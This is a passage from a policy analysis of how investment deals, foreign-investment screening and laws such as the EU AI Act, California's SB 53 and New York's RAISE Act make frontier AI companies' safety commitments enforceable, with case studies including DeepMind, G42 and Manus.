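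*DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's profile for The Economist's magazine 1843, reports that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before Google bought DeepMind. Hodson's source was a person familiar with the deal, and the account here relies on the passages that 9to5Google quotes and summarises. The agreement prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally. It also gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do, that DeepMind might create.

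Hassabis said in a 2015 interview that the terms of the sale also ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. Neither company has published the contract, so outsiders don't know how it defined such uses or what exceptions it allowed.

Google's promises were hard to enforce because it had made them to a company that it then owned. A parent company chooses its subsidiary's directors, and those directors would have had to decide to sue Google. They could also have agreed to amend the contract. An independent ethics board might have objected in public, but Google never disclosed who sat on it. The founders' strongest leverage was probably the threat to resign and take researchers with them.

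British ministers also had little power in 2014 over the sale of a company with almost no revenue. Since January 2022, buyers have had to notify the government before taking a stake of more than 25% in many British AI companies, and ministers can now impose conditions. They can do so only on national security grounds, which may not cover a promise about an ethics board.

DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for more independence, which suggests that they didn't fully trust the arrangement. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the talks. The proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those used by non-profit groups. People familiar with the plans said the founders didn't think a single company should control powerful AI. Google replied that this made little sense after it had invested so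 much money. DeepMind did depend on that money. In 2019 alone, it lost about £477 million, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt.

Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. According to Singh, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. It is unclear whether the 2014 contract formally survived, but this board does not look like the neutral one that Tallinn remembered. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own research group. The contract had covered AGI created by DeepMind, but staff from both groups now build models together, so it would be hard to say which ones DeepMind created.

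The limit on military use does not seem to have held either. In 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts, and in 2025 Google removed its public pledge not to use AI for weapons. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, an essay by a former employee, describes a campaign to stop Google from agreeing to military deals that did not restrict autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The campaign suggests that staff could not rely on the 2014 terms.

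The remaining protections are internal. Google DeepMind has a safety framework, and councils of its own executives and researchers review its work, but Google can change both. Hassabis still runs the laboratory from London and may well have more say over Google's AI than he had in 2014, but that influence is personal and would probably end if he left.

### Microsoft's investment in G42

Governments were much more closely involved when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, in April 2024. Microsoft acquired a minority stake of undisclosed size and announced that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board (Microsoft, 2024). The board seat gave Microsoft a kind of access to G42 that Gulf funds are not known to have at American laboratories. G42's chairman, ThePrint notes, is Sheikh Tahnoun, who also chairs MGX.

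The Biden administration backed Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 as part of a plan to block Chinese influence in the Gulf, according to a New York Times report cited by Mobile World Live. The New York Times had earlier reported that G42 had links to the Chinese government and its military industry, which G42 denied. AP's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in AI firm G42* reports that G42 had already said it would cut ties with Chinese hardware suppliers because of these concerns. Removing Chinese equipment from G42's operations then became part of the security arrangements for the investment.

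Microsoft and G42 promise to comply with US and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. The promises are in what they call an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, although the parties are the two companies. In their joint announcement, published in wallstreet-online's *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in Abu Dhabi's G42 to Accelerate AI Development*, they say only that they developed the agreement in close consultation with the US and UAE governments.

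Microsoft calls the agreement binding. It told Reuters in May 2024 that it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, so it would not have to rely on Emirati courts. Unlike DeepMind after its sale, Microsoft is an independent party that could take the other side to arbitration. But it is also G42's investor and supplier, and would lose money in a serious dispute. Neither company is publicly known to have invoked the penalties or ended the agreement.

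The US government has more direct leverage over G42, which needs American export licences to buy the most advanced chips. Officials who suspected that G42 was passing technology to China could refuse the next licence. In theory they could also refuse one over a dangerous model, but there is no public evidence that they have made model testing a condition.

Most of the agreement's publicly known terms concern security. Replacing a Chinese server may stop data from leaking, but it doesn't change what a model will help users do. The promise on responsible AI is the closest to a safety term, but the companies haven't published the text, so outsiders can't tell whether it requires tests for dangerous capabilities, prohibits particular uses or only repeats general principles.

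Separately, G42 signed the Seoul commitments a month after the Microsoft deal, and in February 2025 it published its Frontier AI Safety Framework, which sets thresholds for biological and cyberattack capabilities. The Seoul deadline is enough to explain the framework, since several companies without an investor like Microsoft published theirs at about the same time to meet it. Microsoft may still have encouraged G42, as it had signed the same commitments and had a director on G42's board.

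### The investor rights that bring in CFIUS

US officials influenced the G42 deal mainly through negotiation and export licences. They also have formal powers over foreign investment in the United States. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews these investments for risks to national security. It can clear a deal or negotiate conditions, and the president can block a deal or order the parties to undo it.

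The committee used to deal mainly with investments that gave a foreigner control of an American business. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, explains that a 2018 law extended its powers to some smaller investments in businesses with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A frontier AI company could plausibly qualify on more than one of these grounds. If it does, the committee can review a minority investment of any size that gives the foreign investor one of these rights:

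- access to important technical information that isn't public
- a seat on the board, a place as an observer, or the right to nominate somebody to either
- involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about the critical technology, infrastructure or personal data

A truly passive fund with 9% of the votes would generally escape review, while a fund with 0.5% and a board observer would be open to it. The second fund wouldn't necessarily have to notify the committee, because notification is compulsory only in certain cases. These include many investments in technology that needs an export licence, and purchases of 25% or more of the votes by an investor in which a foreign state holds at least 49%. But the committee can review a deal without being notified, even after completion, and a full review and investigation can take 90 days, so a fund that wants to join a popular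 financing round has an obvious reason to give up its observer.

President Trump made the White House's preference for passive investment explicit in a February 2025 memorandum, which welcomed such investment from all foreign persons and gave as examples shares without voting, board or other governance rights. The regulations exempt some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom from the rules on non-controlling stakes if they meet detailed conditions. A Canadian pension fund might therefore be able to accept a board observer seat that would expose a Qatari fund to review.

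An investor that wanted to protect a safety commitment would need to see unpublished test results, hear the board discuss a release and have some say in the decision. Much the same rights trigger a review. Lawyers could dispute whether a particular test result counts as technical information under the committee's definition, but a sovereign fund can avoid the dispute by not asking for the result.

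The screening rules make it harder for a foreign state to spy on an AI company or influence its research, but they also make it harder for a foreign fund to object when the company drops a safety commitment. The second effect may be small in practice, because no sovereign fund is publicly known to have asked for a right to protect an AI company's safety policy.

### Foreign owners and classified contracts

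A company that wants to hold classified US contracts faces a stricter examination of its owners, in which officials assess whether it is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct it in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work, even if that power is not used. The company must declare any foreign person who owns 5% or more of a class of its shares. SoftBank's stake in OpenAI would be well above that level.

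A foreign-owned company can still qualify for classified work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees most classified contractors, chooses a remedy according to how much power the foreign owner has.

| Remedy | When the agency uses it | What happens to the foreign owner's power |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner has no right to a board seat | The owner keeps its votes, but the board certifies that it will have no access to classified information |
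| Security control agreement | The owner has a right to a board seat but doesn't control the company | The owner's representative sits beside at least one outside director approved by the agency |
| Special security agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | The owner keeps some board seats, but outside directors must outnumber its representatives, and access to the most sensitive secrets may need extra approval |
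| Proxy agreement or voting trust | The owner controls the company and must be almost completely separated from it | US citizens with security clearances exercise the owner's votes, leaving it the profits and a say in a few matters such as a sale, merger or bankruptcy |

Under every remedy stronger than a board resolution, the company must set up a Government Security Committee on its board. Its members are the outside directors or proxy holders, plus any directors who are company officers with security clearances. The committee oversees the controls on visits, electronic communications and technology transfers between the company and its foreign owner, and the company reports to the agency on these controls every year. If the controls fail, the agency can invalidate or revoke the company's clearance, which would threaten its classified contracts.

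OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a much broader task than a Government Security Committee, which protects classified and export-controlled information and has no mandate to judge whether a product is dangerous. But OpenAI's committee depends more on the company's own choices. Officials vet the members of a Government Security Committee, and the company could quickly lose business after a failure. No government agency has to approve the members of OpenAI's committee, although the two attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's undertakings.

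The design of the FOCI rules could also serve safety. A law could require a company to have outside directors approved by the government and to report yearly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's body for testing AI models. The company would lose government contracts if the directors ignored a dangerous result. The FOCI rules have no such safety requirements, so a contractor could comply with them and still sell a model that helps untrained people make pathogens.

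CFIUS can set broader conditions, including ones that reach far into a company's ordinary business. When President Trump allowed Nippon Steel to buy US Steel in 2025, the security agreement gave the US government a "golden share" with vetoes over decisions such as moving the headquarters. By similar reasoning, officials could presumably require a foreign buyer of an American AI laboratory to let CAISI test each model before release.

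CFIUS can act only on risks that arise from the foreign investment, so it couldn't impose such a condition on an American buyer of the same laboratory. A foreign owner could probably also end the condition by selling the laboratory to Americans, even though the sale wouldn't make the models any less dangerous.

### China's order to unwind the Manus purchase

Chinese regulators used comparable powers in 2026 to make Meta give up Manus, a company that makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks such as research or coding with little human input). According to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), Manus began in Wuhan and Beijing and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. Meta announced that December that it was buying the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

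China's commerce ministry announced on 8 January 2026 that it was assessing Meta's acquisition of Manus, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. In March the authorities barred Manus co-founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the foreign investment and told the parties to revoke the deal. The announcement, reported in English in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), is one sentence long and gives no reasons.

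Zhou describes the acquisition as proposed, but O'Melveny reports that it had closed in December and Meta had already integrated Manus's operations. If so, it would be the first completed deal that China has unwound under its 2021 rules on foreign investment. Later events fit O'Melveny's version. In *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, Stan (2026) reports that by June Meta had put up a data firewall and told staff to phase out Manus, while the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back.

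Manus said in August that it would delete some user data as part of its separation from Meta, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, in the state-run Global Times, reports that the company formally became independent again in September. On 8 October, Manus's parent company announced more than $500 million in new funding. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose title gives the sum in Singapore dollars, names Boyu Capital and IDG Capital as the lead investors.

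On paper, the deal took place outside China. Chambers' *Offshore shell, onshore roots* points out that the buyer was incorporated in Delaware and the company operating Manus was in Singapore. But Zhou explains that Chinese regulators look past the corporate structure to where the technology, staff and data came from. They also define control broadly. A foreign investor with less than half the shares can have control if it can materially influence the company's decisions, personnel, finance or technology.

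The regulators also had practical ways to apply pressure. The co-founders couldn't leave China, and Meta earned more than $18 billion from Chinese customers in 2024, mostly from advertising. It isn't publicly known whether officials threatened that revenue, but Meta had a lot to lose from a long dispute.

The order contains no explanation, so its purpose has to be inferred. Zhou suggests that officials wanted to keep strategic technology and data under Chinese control, prevent companies from avoiding the rules by moving to Singapore, and protect China's position against the United States. None of these reasons concerns whether an autonomous agent might behave dangerously. No public condition required Manus to test its agents or limit what they do, under Meta's ownership or afterwards.

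The order nevertheless brought about in four months or so a change of ownership that DeepMind's leaders couldn't negotiate in years. But it may weaken other founders' bargaining position. DeepMind could accept less money in exchange for an ethics board because it had more than one possible buyer. O'Melveny expects the Manus decision to discourage foreign acquisitions of AI companies with Chinese origins, and founders with fewer possible buyers will find it harder to insist on safety terms.

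### Anthropic's rule on who owns its customers

AI companies can also screen their customers' owners. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies controlled by owners in places where it doesn't offer its products, such as China, even if the companies operate elsewhere. The ban covers any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places (Anthropic, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group, for instance, can no longer be a customer.

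Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff prefer. It also feared they would use Claude for military purposes or to improve their own models through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) calls this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China in this way. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the restriction would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

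Indirect ownership can make the 50% test harder to apply. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in London. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company an economic interest of 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% in the London firm. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the London firm. Anthropic doesn't specify in its announcement which method it uses. The London firm would probably lose access either way, because the rule covers companies whose ownership structure subjects them to control from China, and meeting the 50% test is only one way that can happen.

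Anthropic wrote this rule, decides which customers it covers and could withdraw it at any time. Neither customers nor governments can enforce it unless a law requires the same thing. The lost revenue is some evidence that the company meant it. The rule is mostly a security condition, because it restricts who can use Claude and doesn't change how the model behaves for other customers. It also follows the distinction Amodei drew when he defended Gulf investment, between control, which he saw as dangerous, and a minority stake, which he saw as an acceptable risk.

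Manus could come under this rule. Ji said in 2025 that its agents ran partly on Claude. AsiaOne cites a report by The Information that Manus has considered a joint venture incorporated in China to prepare for a Hong Kong listing. If control of Manus moved to China, Anthropic's policy would require it to refuse Manus service, and Manus would need to run its agents on models from developers with different safety policies.

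## Working under the rules of several jurisdictions

Laws on developing or selling AI models apply to every company that meets the legal test, whoever owns it, whereas a condition attached to a deal binds one company and can disappear when the ownership changes again. A company that operates in several countries has to obey several of these laws at once. People in other countries share the protection of the strictest law if the company applies it to all its models, but not if it does only what each country requires.

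### One standard, separate versions or withdrawal

A company that sells a model in a strict market and a lenient one can follow the strict rule in both, sell a different version in each, or leave the strict market. It could also break the rule and risk the penalty, but we assume for now that it obeys.

Let *c* be the cost of meeting the strict rule in the strict market alone, *e* the extra cost of following it in the lenient market too, and *d* the cost of making and maintaining separate versions. One standard costs *c* + *e*, and separate versions cost *c* + *d*. Since *c* appears in both totals, the company prefers one standard when

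*d* > *e*.

The company stays in the strict market only if its profit there, before these costs, exceeds the cheaper total. The figures below are illustrative and in millions of dollars.

| Illustrative rule | Cost in the strict market (*c*) | Extra cost of following it everywhere (*e*) | Cost of separate versions (*d*) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model for dangerous capabilities | 50 | 5 | 400 | One standard |
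| Wait three months before release | 30 | 300 | 2 | Separate release dates |

For the testing rule, one standard costs 50 + 5 = $55 million, while separate versions cost 50 + 400 = $450 million because the company would have to train a second model. For the waiting rule, one standard costs 30 + 300 = $330 million, mostly in lost sales, while separate release dates cost 30 + 2 = $32 million. A company subject to both rules would therefore test the model for everyone and delay release only in the strict market, at a total cost of 55 + 32 = $87 million. It would leave the strict market if it earned less than that there, which is why a large economy can impose rules that a small one can't.

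The extra cost *e* can be close to zero, or even negative, if customers in the lenient market also want a tested model. But the calculation applies only if one product can satisfy both laws. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports a counterexample from Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade group: some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do so. When rules conflict like this, a company may have to choose between offering separate versions and withdrawing from a market.

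### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies' choices spread European Union rules to the rest of the world. She gives five conditions for it. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the will to make them strict. The rules must also apply to what she calls an inelastic target, meaning something that can't easily move away. Consumers are an example because they rarely emigrate to escape a product rule, whereas capital moves easily. Companies must also find it impractical or too expensive to divide their products or production between markets, which is roughly the condition *d* > *e*.

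The EU's AI Act applies to models sold in the EU, a market of about 450 million people, so a company can't avoid it by moving its headquarters from Paris to San Francisco. The Act is stricter than any US federal law on AI models, but it is less certain that the EU can enforce it. The European Commission's AI Office has a lead scientific adviser from Oxford and the support of a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. However, according to an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as computing use and test results.

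Frontier AI only partly meets Bradford's last condition. Training and evaluation are hard to divide by country. A developer trains an expensive model once and usually serves it to customers everywhere, so the results of testing whether it can help with biological weapons matter in every market. Security is just as hard to divide, because a thief who copies the weights from a data centre in Texas has the same model that customers use in Frankfurt.

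Release dates and features are much easier to vary by country. A company can switch off a feature for users in one country, set a different age limit or launch three months later. A strict law can therefore lead a company to test all its models and protect all its weights, but still fail to prevent a dangerous release elsewhere. If the tests go badly, the company can, for example, keep the model out of Europe and sell it in the United States.

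Developers have already split their releases in this way. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, months after its American launch, and OpenAI released its video generator Sora there in February 2025, more than two months after the US release. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, the licence for the versions that could interpret images gave no rights to companies based in the EU. These cases are good evidence that companies can easily divide their releases. However, all three predate the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, and privacy law was a major reason in at least the Bard and Llama cases, so they are poor evidence that the Act's safety duties cause delays.

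Rules can also spread when other governments copy them. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) examines both this legal route and the commercial one, and treats the spread of rules as a matter of degree. It divides each of Bradford's factors into two to four components. But it focuses on the Commission's April 2021 draft, which had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so its conclusions don't directly apply to the duties that now matter most to frontier companies.

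### What the EU can enforce

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that all developers of these models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model.

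The AI Office can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The law bases the maximum fine on turnover from the previous financial year, so the maximum can rise sharply from one year to the next for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion would limit a fine imposed in 2026 to about $138 million. A full year at the $81 billion annual rate the company had reached by the end of October would raise the limit to about $2.4 billion.

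The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a standard way to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *AI Act*, a guide by the law firm UGGC Avocats, summarises the safety chapter's main measures: developers are to write and update a safety framework, identify systemic risks and work out scenarios in which those risks could occur.

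Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the duties behind it are legally binding. A signatory relies on its safety framework as evidence that it obeys the Act. If it stops following the framework, it loses much of that evidence, and the Commission can investigate whether it has broken the law. A regulator that holds no shares in the company and may be on another continent can therefore indirectly enforce the company's own promise.

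The Commission used its powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered security, independent testing and monitoring of models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

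By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent safety incidents. Uuk reports that it asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Two American companies had to explain their incidents to a European regulator, which is fairly direct evidence that selling abroad adds scrutiny. It is unclear whether that scrutiny also changes their behaviour. The open letter to EU leaders called for following up the information requests with the Act's stronger measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market, which suggests that the Commission hadn't yet used them.

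If a company's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test the model itself. Testing requires access to the model, which Europe can't be sure of getting because overseas testers lost access to American models under a US order of June 2026.

### Who signed the EU Code

Most of the large Western developers signed the whole Code. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral from France and Cohere from Canada. A year earlier, Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 companies. All the companies Euronews named, including OpenAI, Google and Mistral, were still on the Commission's list in 2026.

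Meta refused to sign the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025). He objected that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta was still not on the Commission's list in September 2026.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and the Commission still lists it as a signatory to that chapter alone. xAI said it "supports AI safety" in a statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. Outlook Business (2025) reports that the company considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful. So xAI's objection, unlike Meta's, did not extend to the safety measures.

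The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list either. A company may be absent because it objects to the Code, prefers another method of compliance or sees little value in the European market, and the list doesn't show which reason applies.

Refusing to sign the Code doesn't remove a company's legal duties. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and they can still sign at any time. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta presumably thought that avoiding the Code's extra measures was worth giving up these benefits. Its refusal is some evidence of how burdensome Meta found the Code, but little evidence of how well Meta tests its models.

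### California, New York and Illinois

Companies' promises are more directly enforceable under California's SB 53 than in the EU. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can sue it if it doesn't. Large developers are those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had annual revenue above $500 million. According to PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

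Outsiders would rarely know that a company had skipped an internal test, so the law also protects employees who report it. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), developers can't use contracts to stop covered employees from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give staff a way to raise such concerns anonymously inside the company.

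SB 53 holds a company to its current framework only until the company replaces it. The company can lower its standards by making a material change to the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a short reason within 30 days.

The fines are also small for companies of this size. A California Legislature analysis puts the maximum at $1 million per violation. At its October 2026 rate, Anthropic would earn that much revenue in about six and a half minutes. A large developer would probably worry more about the publicity, or other lawsuits that relied on the state's findings, than about the fine.

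California legislators had considered a stronger bill. According to another of the legislature's analyses, amendments lowered the maximum fine from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made assessments of models for internal use confidential. An earlier draft would also have required yearly independent audits from 2030, CalMatters reported. Illinois has adopted an audit law, so someone outside the company checks a developer's promise there.

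New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. It largely repeats California's rules on frameworks, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes some stricter duties. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A company that wants to meet the New York deadline will need staff and software that can spot an incident quickly, and would have little reason to maintain a slower system elsewhere, although it could still take the full 15 days to report to California.

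New York also requires every large developer to tell a new state office who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, and to file again every two years or whenever the ownership changes. The 5% threshold would cover SoftBank's stake in OpenAI but not GIC's much smaller stake in Anthropic. The law requires only disclosure, so a foreign owner doesn't have to give up any rights.

The two states' laws became more alike partly because New York weakened its own. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment cut the maximum fines to a tenth, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendment also adopted California's revenue threshold, so fewer companies face the additional duties.

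### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations have to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and submit the results to the science ministry. Foreign companies above certain sizes must appoint a representative in the country. Developers had already promised risk assessments in the Seoul commitments, but the ministry can now order a company to correct a failure. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing any, so for now the act isn't much of a financial deterrent.

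Chinese regulators can stop a service from launching. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, regulators test chatbots before the public can use them. Much of the testing concerns banned content, especially political content, and a model can pass by refusing the questions it is expected to refuse, without anyone checking whether it could help with a cyberattack.

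Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI made broader promises about severe risks when they signed the Seoul commitments, but the 2023 rules don't make most of those promises legal duties. The rules also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer can use one set of filters there and another abroad, so the rules have little effect on its services elsewhere. They have even less effect on Anthropic, which doesn't offer Claude in mainland China.

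| Law | What makes a safety promise enforceable | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission checks compliance with the Act, often using the company's own framework as evidence | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, or restrictions on sale |
| California's SB 53 | The company must follow its published framework | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The company must follow its published framework | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
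| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The ministry can order a company to correct a failure | A fine of up to 30 million won |
| China's generative AI rules | The company must complete an assessment and register before launch | Suspension of the service |

Few other countries have comparable rules. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Any worldwide standard therefore depends on a few jurisdictions, and would be considerably weaker if one or two of them rolled back their rules.

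### Safety documents written for one regulator

A developer can hardly limit its safety framework to its Californian customers. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires as "enterprise-wide", meaning that it covers how the whole company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. If Anthropic promises under the law to run a particular test on a model, customers in Tokyo and Los Angeles both use the tested model.

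The law also applies to companies that refused a similar request elsewhere. Meta rejected the EU's Code, but it is headquartered in California and has revenue far above $500 million. If it has trained a model above the computing threshold, which is very likely, it must publish a framework and follow it. Californian officials can then enforce promises that Meta declined to make to the Commission through the Code, and Europeans can read the framework on Meta's website.

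It is harder to show that these laws caused companies to write frameworks in the first place. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. The EU released its Code and California passed SB 53 that year, but the voluntary deadline agreed in Seoul also fell that February. Several companies had written their frameworks before any law required it, and legislators then used these documents as models. The laws probably did more to preserve the frameworks than to create them.

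Legal requirements may also have made the frameworks more cautious in their wording. When a regulator can punish a company for breaking its own promises, ambitious promises carry legal risk, and the company's lawyers have a reason to remove any that the law doesn't require. Anthropic's separate compliance frameworks, which critics consider weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy, fit this pattern.

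Anthropic also dropped the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing alone is weak evidence that the law led to the change, especially as the company blamed competition and the policy is not part of its compliance documents. Comparing each company's framework before and after the law applied to it would be a clearer test. If the promises required by law survived while others disappeared, that would be fairly strong evidence that companies were reducing their commitments to the legal minimum.

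### Efforts to weaken the strictest rules

If a developer can't sell separate versions of its model in different markets, it has to follow one state's strict law everywhere. This gives it more reason to fight the law than a company that could sell a separate version in that state, because weakening the law would lower its costs in every market.

A company can cite one government's rules when asking another to relax its own. In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI asked the state's governor to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This could have reduced duplicate paperwork, but it could also have left California unable to enforce anything that the other agreement omitted. New York accepted a much narrower version of the idea. Its officials can approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards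 for reporting incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

In the United States, companies have mostly asked Congress for pre-emption, a federal law that overrides state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites a CCIA estimate that pre-emption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The argument about duplicated costs also seems weaker for frontier safety than for other AI law, because New York has copied so much from California. At the panel Keith reported on, Schruers warned that some services might leave states with burdensome rules, but he was thinking particularly of smaller businesses, which are exempt from SB 53's strictest duties.

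Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. The administration then tried to act without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws it considered "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal rules already override some state laws, such as Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no power to override them.

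Pressure can lead a state to change its AI law even without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued. EPIC said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. The 2024 law covered a broader range of AI systems than SB 53 does.

Utah's case is closer to frontier safety. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, proposed a bill with the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53 and a similar duty to publish a safety plan. It passed a state House committee without opposition. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. California's governor had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according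 to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Utah was following it until the White House intervened, although the bill might have failed anyway. Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill.

The US administration has opposed European rules as well. Bertuzzi reports that it criticised the Commission's confirmation of the Code as an official way to comply with the AI Act. The federal government can't override the Act the way it might override a state law, so the American companies that signed the Code still have to satisfy the Commission.

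A federal law could also strengthen the state rules, depending on its form. A federal ceiling would stop states from going further than Congress, while a federal floor would set a minimum that states could add to. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The original version of their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

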